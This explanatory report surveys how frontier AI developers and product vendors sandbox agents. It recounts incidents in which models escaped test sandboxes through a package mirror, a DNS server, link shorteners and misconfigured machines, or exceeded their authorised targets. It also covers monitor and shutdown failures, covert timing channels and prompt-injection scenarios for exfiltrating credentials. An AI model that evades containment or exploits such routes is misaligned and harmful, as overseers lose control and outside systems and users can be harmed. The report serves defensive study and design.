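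Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to what it calls "more robust isolation", but gave few details. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used the company's sandbox tooling, the monitors detected no model breaking through the boundary to reach something forbidden outside. They did detect models exploiting several misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. Bad configuration therefore seems to have been a more common problem at Anthropic than weak sandboxes, and a stronger virtual machine does little to prevent misconfiguration.

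AISI already used virtual machines in July, and its announced changes are to the network and to monitoring.

### No live internet, even indirectly

In July, one of OpenAI's agents took over the machine that hosted its sandbox and then got out through the package mirror. Virtual machines alone would not have prevented this. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. An agent that takes over its sandbox may be able to switch off the rules enforced there, but the cluster's rules still apply. Additional controls should prevent a machine or service that has been taken over from changing its own network limits or opening new routes.

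OpenAI's rules also bar high-risk work from "transitive" access, which means reaching the internet through another system that is online, as the mirror was. Its engineers have removed some shared services they considered vulnerable, and in August they were still isolating, restricting or replacing the rest.

The August design kept one opening, a service that supplies cached web pages. Lower-risk research could also use it to fetch live pages, with permission granted case by case. A cache keeps agents offline only if it returns stored pages and never forwards requests, and OpenAI had reason to be wary because its earlier web cache had let agents reach the internet. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training or testing workload used that earlier cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, and then a small application there that relayed their traffic to other sites.

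On September 20 a model in training got online by another route, a badly configured DNS server, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. DNS servers translate website names into network addresses. Nearly every network has one, and it is easy to overlook as a possible way out. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until October 1.

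On October 23, OpenAI announced that all training of its most advanced models now takes place without access to the live web. The models search and browse a stored copy instead. Constantin writes that this rule will stay until better safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the new containment also covers evaluation.

Anthropic had made a similar move two weeks earlier. Its computing clusters already blocked all outbound traffic by default because of a security effort that began in April, but that setting did not cover Irregular's machines. On October 9 the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

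The same day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious misbehaviour on the live web. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but the use of link shorteners shows that a restricted fetching tool, a popular compromise between open internet access and none, can be bypassed.

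AISI still allows some internet access to keep its tests realistic, but staff must now justify it for an evaluation. Its cyber tests used to have access by default. AISI is also building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. Such controls could let an agent download a tool from a named site but not post anything there. This keeps tests more realistic than OpenAI's stored web does, but someone has to get the rules right for each range.

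### Watching a run and stopping it

OpenAI's new monitoring system first runs small detectors, called activation classifiers, on the model's internal activity at every token (the word or word fragment it produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

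That default matters because OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue on June 27. Under the new rule, doubt should lead to a pause. OpenAI estimates that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but it seems plausible because the agents had been so active for so long.

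An hour can still be too long: the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI reached real systems in about that time.

The September incident showed that detection had improved greatly since July, but stopping a run had become the weak point. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, and a mechanism to end them if nobody responded to an alert.

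Anthropic has built a classifier that intervenes earlier. If a model probes its environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the harness carries it out, immediately ends the task and alerts a person. Hacking tests make this difficult because they ask the model to attack things, so the classifier has to distinguish an attack on the target from an attack on the sandbox. A mistake either ends a legitimate run or lets a bad one continue.

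AISI, which lacked such monitoring in July, is introducing a system that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

The table gives the position when each organisation last described it. Engineers may since have finished some of the items in the right-hand column.

| Organisation | In place | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines required for high-risk code; two network layers for that code; no live web in frontier training; monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | Replacing or restricting the remaining shared services; tools to halt evaluations by type; automatic termination when staff do not respond; continuous attack-testing by AI agents |
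| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests; outbound traffic blocked by default on clusters; no live internet in internal evaluations; a classifier that stops runs | Review of training environments that are still paused; an updated classifier for some of them; controls against staff running agents with weaker protections |
| AISI | Virtual machines; internet access only with a justification | Fine-grained network controls on cyber ranges; live monitoring; extra checks that tasks are solvable |

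These accounts cover three organisations and are no guide to how Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers isolate their models.

### Differences in training and internal use

A classifier that stops runs is harder to use in training than in testing. If a stopped run simply gets a low score, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to leave the sandbox alone. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier for training to avoid rewarding evasion. By the end of August, the company had resumed most reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier.

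Anthropic also treats the quality of training tasks as part of the problem. In April, before any of the break-ins became public, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

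Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which cheating was possible, to see how such defects affect its behavior. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack both internal and outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Another language model simulated all the tool calls, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would behave this way on a real network. It does suggest that careless training makes models harder to contain later.

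The companies rely less on sandboxes for internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, calls for sandboxing during research, and for alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI also tightened isolation, encrypted the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) and monitored complete records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. From August 7, it required monitoring whenever anyone at the company used Astra with tools.

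Anthropic applies either sandboxing or classifiers to the most autonomous kinds of internal agent use, so an internal agent may run without a sandbox. Automated reviewers check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, and the company has extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by frontier agents. These controls are understandably lighter than those for testing and training, since an internal agent is useful largely because it can reach the company's systems. A developer's strict rules for testing and training are therefore little evidence of how well it contains the same model once its own engineers start using it.

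### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Because the incidents it reported on July 30 took place on another company's machines, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface through which software sends text to the model, and the keys to that interface should stay outside the sandbox.
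- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise closely, with no internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The model's instructions should be to stop and report if it gets out.
- Confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
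- State in every prompt which targets, actions and network connections are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. The monitor should know the scope, and should alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves it.

When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Customers who use Claude with its normal safeguards do not have to follow these practices. Anthropic says it follows the practices itself, and it has let outside cyber evaluations resume under them. It was also preparing companion rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

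A commitment of this kind depends on checking, and the practices do not specify who confirms that a tester has complied. Anthropic has some leverage because it decides who gets its unreleased models. The practices could also help other developers that use Irregular, as Meta and Google did. If Irregular adopts a connection check for Anthropic's tests, it has little reason to omit the check from other developers' tests. Irregular has begun to publish detailed reports on why the incidents occurred, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

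### One cyber evaluation from set-up to shutdown

Suppose an outside tester follows the strictest of these rules while measuring how well an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network.

The tester first builds the simulated network and the agent's sandbox out of virtual machines and loads every software package the agent might need, so the sandbox does not need a package mirror that can reach the internet. The harness and the API key stay outside the sandbox. A second set of network rules, on equipment that the sandbox cannot change, blocks all traffic except the connection to the model.

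Next, the tester checks from inside the sandbox that the internet is unreachable. The model then tries to find a way out under supervision. Anthropic recommends letting it try at length, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs, and the model will probably find a weakness in one of them even if the chance in each run is only one in a thousand.

The tester also confirms that the challenge can be solved, which includes checking that the target machines are switched on. An agent whose target is offline will often start looking for something else to attack. The prompt then names the permitted targets and includes the instruction "You should not access the internet." If the wording were instead "You do not have internet access" and this turned out to be false, the model would have a reason to think, as Claude models did, that any real system it meets is part of the simulation.

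While the agent works, the monitor compares its actions with the scope. If the agent starts to scan addresses outside the simulated network, the monitor blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person, who decides whether to stop the other runs. After July it would be sensible to stop them by default, since agents at both OpenAI and AISI built on what other agents had left behind. AISI stopped every run when it discovered its incident and also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

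Of the summer's three kinds of failure, the machines that Irregular left online by mistake would have been the easiest to catch under these rules, because the check before each evaluation would very probably have revealed the connection.

The rule most relevant to OpenAI's broken boundary is the ban on indirect internet access. It would have blocked the route through the mirror, even though the flaws in the mirror's software were unknown at the time, because the mirror would have been offline. But OpenAI adopted the ban in August and a model still got online through a DNS server in September, so the ban works only if engineers find every indirect route. Checking that tasks were solvable might have reduced the agents' motive, since much of their discussion was about tasks that no model had ever solved. However, an unsolved task may still be solvable, and a tester who removed all unsolved tasks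 could no longer measure the most capable models.

AISI deliberately connected its July test to the internet. Anthropic's default of no internet access would have prevented the harm, and controls that allowed downloads but blocked posts to GitHub probably would have too. AISI's new rule that staff must justify internet access is weaker by itself, because the staff running the test had a reason for the connection and might well have been able to justify it. When tests do go online, preventing harm depends heavily on the live monitor and on a prompt that rules out deceiving people.

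### How far the sandboxes hold

OpenAI has published the results of a large red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Constantin, teams of OpenAI's strongest models, including a forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens.

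Some agents combined several bugs to escape from microVMs. Others sent signals between separate machines through timing effects in shared hardware, similar to the slowdown signal Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI added monitoring for these hidden channels and sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several open-source isolation projects, including gVisor and Kata Containers.

OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, and it expects future models to find flaws it does not know about. This conclusion is narrower than a claim that the sandbox prevents escape, and it depends on the monitors and on a shutdown system that failed in September. OpenAI also ran the exercise on its own systems with its own models. Still, an exercise this large that leads to published flaws and fixes is better evidence than a company's assurance that its sandbox is secure.

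*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, describes a public benchmark in which an agent has to break out of a container and retrieve a flag from a second sandbox around it. The researchers planted weaknesses, including configuration mistakes, excessive privileges and kernel flaws, and found that language models could identify and exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview has saturated this benchmark. The result applies to containers with known weaknesses and does not show that a well-maintained virtual machine would fail. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network.

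How often models try to get past their sandbox's limits matters as well as how skilled they are. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped at those limits and returned to the user, but an internal model built to work for long periods often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Later training seems to have helped. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that, in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but the company had just studied this problem closely, and the next unwanted behaviour may look different. AISI argues that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

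Some security experts want to go further and disconnect such tests completely. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that several experts think ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI said in October that full isolation was not yet possible, because tests need some outside links to run and for people to monitor them. Even Anthropic's strictest configuration keeps the connection to the model.

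## How are AI agents isolated in the products people use?

A developer testing its own model can decide everything the model can access, but in a product the customer decides much of this, because an agent is useful only if it can work with the customer's files, accounts and websites. Vendors therefore supply a sandbox with default settings that people can loosen or turn off, and these defaults differ considerably between products.

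### Agents in the vendor's cloud

Isolation is simplest when the agent works on a copy of the user's project on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can discard the machine if the agent damages it.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can use the network to install the software the project needs, and it holds any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user has turned on internet access. If the agent meets a malicious instruction while offline, it can't steal those secrets or send anything out directly. It can still write bad code into the project, so someone should review its changes.

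Google's hosted agents also start without outside network access, and customers can allow it by listing permitted domains, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Google's *Environments in managed agents* explains that a developer can request a fresh sandbox or reopen an old one with its files and packages. Reusing a sandbox saves installation time, but anything harmful that an earlier job picked up may still be there. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives each cloud agent a dedicated machine and never asks the user to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code also runs in isolated cloud environments, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025).

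Cloud agents are less useful for some work because they cannot reach a database on the user's laptop or a program that runs only there. The code sandbox on Anthropic's chat website keeps no files between sessions and cannot access the user's files. Anthropic says these restrictions mean the sandbox can do very little damage, but they also limit what Claude can do with it.

### Agents on the user's own machine

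Coding agents on laptops mostly rely on operating-system restrictions on a process, the lightest kind of isolation. Seatbelt enforces these restrictions on Macs, and bubblewrap and Landlock enforce them on Linux. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) explains that Cursor rejected virtual machines on Macs because they start too slowly and use too much memory. Cursor chose Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses.

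The table compares four coding agents using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (as of June 2026), Cursor (*Run Modes* and *sandbox.json reference*), and Google (*Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*). WSL2 is a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

| Agent | Mechanism | On by default? | File limits | Network limits | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt; bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2; nothing on Windows itself | No | Writes only in the project and a temporary folder; reads almost anywhere | No sites at first; new ones need approval | Change one setting; users can also exempt commands or approve a retry outside the sandbox |
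| Codex | Seatbelt; bubblewrap on Linux; its own sandbox on Windows | Yes | Writes only in the project and temporary folders | No access | Choose full access, or use the `--yolo` option, which also ends approvals |
| Cursor | Seatbelt; Landlock on Linux; WSL2 on Windows | Yes, in the recommended mode, for commands that can run in it | Writes only in the project and temporary folders; reads almost anywhere | A built-in list of developer sites, plus the user's own | Choose "Run Everything", or disable it in the settings file |
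| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt, or a choice of containers | No | With the default Mac profile, writes only in the project; broad reads | With the default Mac profile, open | Leave it off |

These file limits prevent damage better than they protect secrets. Anthropic warns that, by default, a sandboxed command can still read files that hold credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to hide, so users have to name them. Cursor's default also lets the agent read the folder with the user's SSH keys, which unlock other machines. Since October 1, Cursor has offered a stricter mode in which the agent needs the user's approval to read files outside the project.

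Because these agents can read so many files, a secret's safety depends mostly on the network limits. Cursor's built-in list of allowed sites lets an agent install packages without interruption, but it includes all of GitHub and Google's APIs, some of which accept uploads. Anthropic warns against allowing sites as broad as GitHub. Codex has the safest network default of the four because its commands start with no network access.

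The Claude Code sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and locally installed connectors run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), Codex moved in August to sandboxes that "fail closed", which normally means a command doesn't run if its sandbox fails.

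A project's files can be dangerous before any sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup, and those settings could make it run an attacker's command before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

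Less is clear about Antigravity, Google's newer coding product. DeepakNess reports in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that its sandbox came to Macs first and was off by default. In the command-line version, the sandbox blocks network access unless the user changes a setting, according to *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*. Both sources are personal blogs, and the defaults may have changed since.

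Employers can remove some of these choices. Anthropic lets administrators require the sandbox and forbid retries outside it. OpenAI limits its own staff to Codex's two sandboxed modes and blocks open-ended internet access, so they cannot choose the full-access mode it offers customers.

Anthropic chose a stronger barrier for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because it does not expect the typical user to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected, and the user's credentials stay outside. The whole agent originally ran in the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop out of the machine but kept code execution inside, and it says this change made little difference to security.

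### Permission prompts

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. The agent could read files without asking, but it needed the user's approval to edit a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, users began approving requests without much attention. Anthropic put the approval rate at roughly 93% in May 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August.

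Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most of the commands users approved were probably safe. During each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but this doesn't explain the decline within a session as easily.

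Many users turn off the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Users still refuse when the question is meaningful to them, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

A sandbox lets an agent act freely inside a boundary and ask for permission only when it needs to cross it, so the agent asks less often. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The figure comes from internal use, and Anthropic did not say how many people or sessions it covered or how it made the comparison. It also doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Cursor's engineers report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures are hard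 to compare, because Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, and the two products ask about different things.

A sandbox that blocks ordinary work brings back approval fatigue, because the agent keeps asking for permission to leave it and the user is tempted to turn the sandbox off. The agent also has to recognise when the sandbox has blocked it. Early in Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying the same blocked command until the engineers changed the error message to name the restriction responsible.

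Vendors have been moving away from asking users to approve every action. In May, Cursor retired the mode in which users approved each one. By the end of August, Codex had dropped a setting that some users relied on to review edits inside the sandbox. On August 14, Anthropic began making a model the default reviewer in Claude Code.

### Models that review actions

OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Codex keeps the same file and network limits, and commands that stay within them need no review. For other requests, Auto-review considers the user's intentions, the security policy and the likely damage, then approves or refuses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720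 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far in pursuing its task, for example by destroying data. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections designed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added attacks that deleted or altered data, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses minor. The test cases were at least partly artificial, because OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and models attacking the reviewer sometimes misled it into approving a command. A model that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where there is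 no review.

Anthropic's auto mode can work without a sandbox. In this mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project freely, and sends most other actions to a classifier. Anthropic lists dozens of things that the classifier blocks by default, such as sending sensitive data outside or destroying files that existed before the session. Claude Code leaves the contents of files and web pages out of what it sends to the classifier, so hostile text in them cannot influence the classifier directly. A separate check scans that material for prompt injections. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

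Auto mode is now the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code, while the sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's default protection therefore depends on a model's judgement. OpenAI's starts with a sandbox and, as of June, still asked the user to approve actions outside it unless the user had chosen Auto-review. Cursor's recommended mode combines the two approaches, running commands in a sandbox where it can and sending most of the rest to a classifier.

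Reviewers appear to do much better than tired people. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The safety organisation Apollo Research also tested it with artificial attacks, and improvements made during the exercise cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. That rate is still a concern when an attacker can try repeatedly.

In a comparison of prompt injections that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks off, so the test is very weak evidence of what auto mode adds. It is better evidence of what safeguards add in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review. Trajectory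 Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in both companies' browser products, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Reviewers have particular trouble when the harmful request appears to come from the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code as part of an internal exercise. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would reliably have stopped it, because its model-based defences check for departures from what the user wants, and this instruction came from the user.

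### A hidden instruction on a web page

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent opens a web page about the error message. The page contains hidden instructions to take the developer's cloud-access key from a file in the home folder and send it to an attacker. Assume the model obeys and no reviewer intervenes.

| Limits in force | The key | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
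| None | The agent reads it and sends it | Anything the developer could do on the machine |
| Files only | The agent cannot read it | Take the project's code and any secrets in it |
| Network only | The agent reads it but cannot send it | Plant a change that sends the key later |
| Files and network | The agent can neither read it nor send it | Damage the project, or misuse an approved site |

File limits keep the agent inside the project folder, so it can't reach a key stored elsewhere. The agent can still read anything in the folder, and developers do leave passwords there.

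If a sandbox limits only network access, the agent can't contact the attacker, but it can still change files anywhere on the machine. Some of those files run automatically, such as the script that starts whenever the developer opens a command line. Any instruction the agent adds to that script will run later, outside the sandbox, with ordinary internet access. For this reason, Claude Code and Cursor block sandboxed commands from changing certain startup and configuration files, even inside the project. Claude Code drops this protection if the user turns off its file limits.

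With both kinds of limit in place, the agent would need an approved site that accepts uploads, or a tool that runs outside the sandbox, to get around them. Claude Code's file reader and page fetcher run outside the sandbox, so a user who wants one boundary around everything has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

The file limits in this example cover reading as well as writing, which is stricter than most of the defaults in the earlier table. With Claude Code's sandbox on and its other settings at their defaults, the agent could read the key, and the network limit would be the main obstacle to sending it out. Users can keep the key from the agent by hiding the file or having Claude Code show the agent a placeholder instead.

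By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening the live page, which makes the scenario in the example less likely to start. OpenAI still advises users to treat those results as untrusted.

### Email, browsers and payments

An agent that handles someone's email must be able to connect to the mail service. It can use the same connection to reply to a colleague or to forward the user's contracts to a stranger. File and network rules can't block the second message without also blocking the first, because the user has allowed the agent to send email.

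The same problem arises with payments and logged-in browsers. The traffic looks the same whether the user wanted a purchase or a malicious page prompted it. Some of these tools also run outside the sandbox. For example, when Claude controls the screen from Claude Code, it uses the user's actual desktop, with a separate permission for each application.

Connected services can also carry prompt injections. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project description containing hostile instructions. A connector that runs on someone else's servers can also change after the user has approved it. After an attack, the logs may contain only a successful, authorised request.

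Products try to control the agent's actions directly. Codex can ask for approval when a connected application labels a request as having side effects, and it always asks when the application labels the request destructive. This relies on the application's supplier labeling its tools honestly. Claude Code's classifier blocks browser actions that could send page contents or login details to another site, and Cursor has a setting that stops the agent from using its browser tools automatically.

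A reviewer can catch some misuse of legitimate access that a sandbox would let through. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A sandbox for this task would have had to allow the connection to the cloud provider. Auto mode's reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

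Limiting what an agent's accounts can do is a more dependable protection. An agent that only needs to summarise email can have permission to read but not send, and an agent that shops can have a payment card with a low limit. Asking a person for approval also makes more sense for payments than for shell commands, because purchases are much less frequent and anyone can judge an amount and the name of a shop.

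### Personal agents and open-weight models

Personal agents, such as the open-source program OpenClaw, run on a user's own computer and handle messages, files and appointments. Their appeal depends on broad access. An agent with full access to the machine can read private files, receive text from strangers and send data out, so it could carry out every step in the hidden-instruction example. Coding agents can also run with full access, though OpenAI describes the Codex option that removes both the sandbox and approvals as "not recommended".

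A safer arrangement lets the agent act freely inside an outer boundary. Docker's sandbox runs Gemini CLI without approval prompts and turns off the agent's built-in sandbox, because the outer one takes its place. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes options up to a separate virtual machine and advises that isolation matters most when an agent runs unattended. The outer boundary doesn't protect what the user puts inside it. OpenAI warns that when Codex has full access within a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's credentials. Similarly, running a personal agent on a spare computer doesn't limit the harm it can do through its owner's email account.

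OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises companies that build their own agents to use isolated machines, separate users who must not share data, and allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses. The company that hosts the agent has to set up these protections.

Users of open-weight models have to arrange any isolation themselves, but they can get good tools for free. Anthropic has published the software behind Claude Code's sandbox, and OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review. However, people who run a downloaded model don't get the checks that vendors perform on their own servers, or the improvements that vendors make to their defaults for everyone.

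## How many developers isolate their models today?

"Standard practice" can mean anything from a habit that most companies profess to a rule that none of them may break. Three definitions cover the range:

- Weak: most leading developers say publicly that they isolate high-risk tests.
- Middle: most leading developers isolate their models by default in all four settings (evaluation, training, internal use and deployed products), and an outside party has checked that they do.
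- Strong: isolation is a condition of operating, so a developer without it may not train, test or release a frontier model, and departures from it are rare and reported.

A company can satisfy the weak definition with one sentence in a technical report. The middle definition is much harder to meet. A developer that isolates its hacking tests perfectly still does not meet it if its own engineers' agents have unrestricted access to the company network, or if the sandbox in its product is off by default.

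The answer also depends on who counts as a leading developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which would make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the leaders. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compares companies' safety practices, covers nine developers: those three, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. "Most leading developers" therefore means at least two companies by the first definition and at least five by the second.

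### Ten developers in four settings

The table covers the institute's nine companies and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. "Independently checked" would mean an outside party had examined the boundary itself and published the result. "Stated" means the developer describes isolation as its normal practice, at least for high-risk work. "Partly stated" means the description covers only some of the work, or isolation can be inferred from the developer's other statements. "No public evidence" means the Future of Life Institute looked for the company's monitoring and control plans and reported nothing about isolation. A dash marks an open question, not a failed search, and the developer may well describe a sandbox in a product manual or technical paper.

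| Developer | Evaluation | Training | Internal use | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stated | Stated | Partly stated (staff may use Codex only in its sandboxed modes) | Stated (on by default in Codex) |
| Anthropic | Stated | Partly stated (clusters block outbound traffic by default) | Partly stated (sandboxing or classifiers for the most autonomous agents) | Stated (off by default in Claude Code on a user's machine) |
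| Google | – | – | No public evidence | Stated (off by default in Gemini CLI) |
| Meta | Partly stated | – | No public evidence | – |
| Alibaba | – | Partly stated (one affiliated team) | No public evidence | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | No public evidence (but reports logging and live monitoring) | – |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | – | – | No public evidence | – |
| Moonshot AI | – | – | – | – |

No cell clearly qualifies for the top mark. Products come closest, because anyone can install Codex or Claude Code and attack its sandbox, and outsiders have reported flaws in Anthropic's products. But finding one flaw is not the same as checking the whole boundary. The main candidate among evaluations is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but its scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Outsiders have learned much of what they know about the boundaries around evaluations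 from cases where those boundaries failed.

Some of the marks are judgement calls. Meta gets partial credit for evaluation because it blamed a misconfiguration for giving Muse Spark internet access, which implies that the model should not have had any. Google's confirmation of the May break-ins doesn't describe how it isolates its tests. Alibaba gets partial credit because the ROME team described the agent's cryptocurrency mining as outside the intended sandbox. *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, in The National CIO Review, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached GitHub through a sandbox leak. The model was therefore in a sandbox, but an outside tester may have put it there.

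The dashes under training probably omit more isolation than the other dashes do. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks needs a clean environment for every attempt, so that nothing left over from one attempt affects the next, and containers are a convenient way to provide it. A developer that trains coding agents at scale almost certainly has a sandbox of some kind. It is much harder to guess whether that sandbox can open outside connections, which is what both ROME's developers and OpenAI had trouble with.

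For open-weight developers, the products column can only cover services that they host themselves, because nobody counts how many people sandbox a downloaded model.

### Nine of 30 agents in the AI Agent Index

The best survey of products, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 of 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be publicly available, be able to do general-purpose work with limited supervision, and have either substantial public interest or a significant company behind it. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five were browser agents and 13 were enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. The criteria excluded agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and agents that companies use only internally.

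Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information available by December 31, 2025, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test how any agent behaved. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

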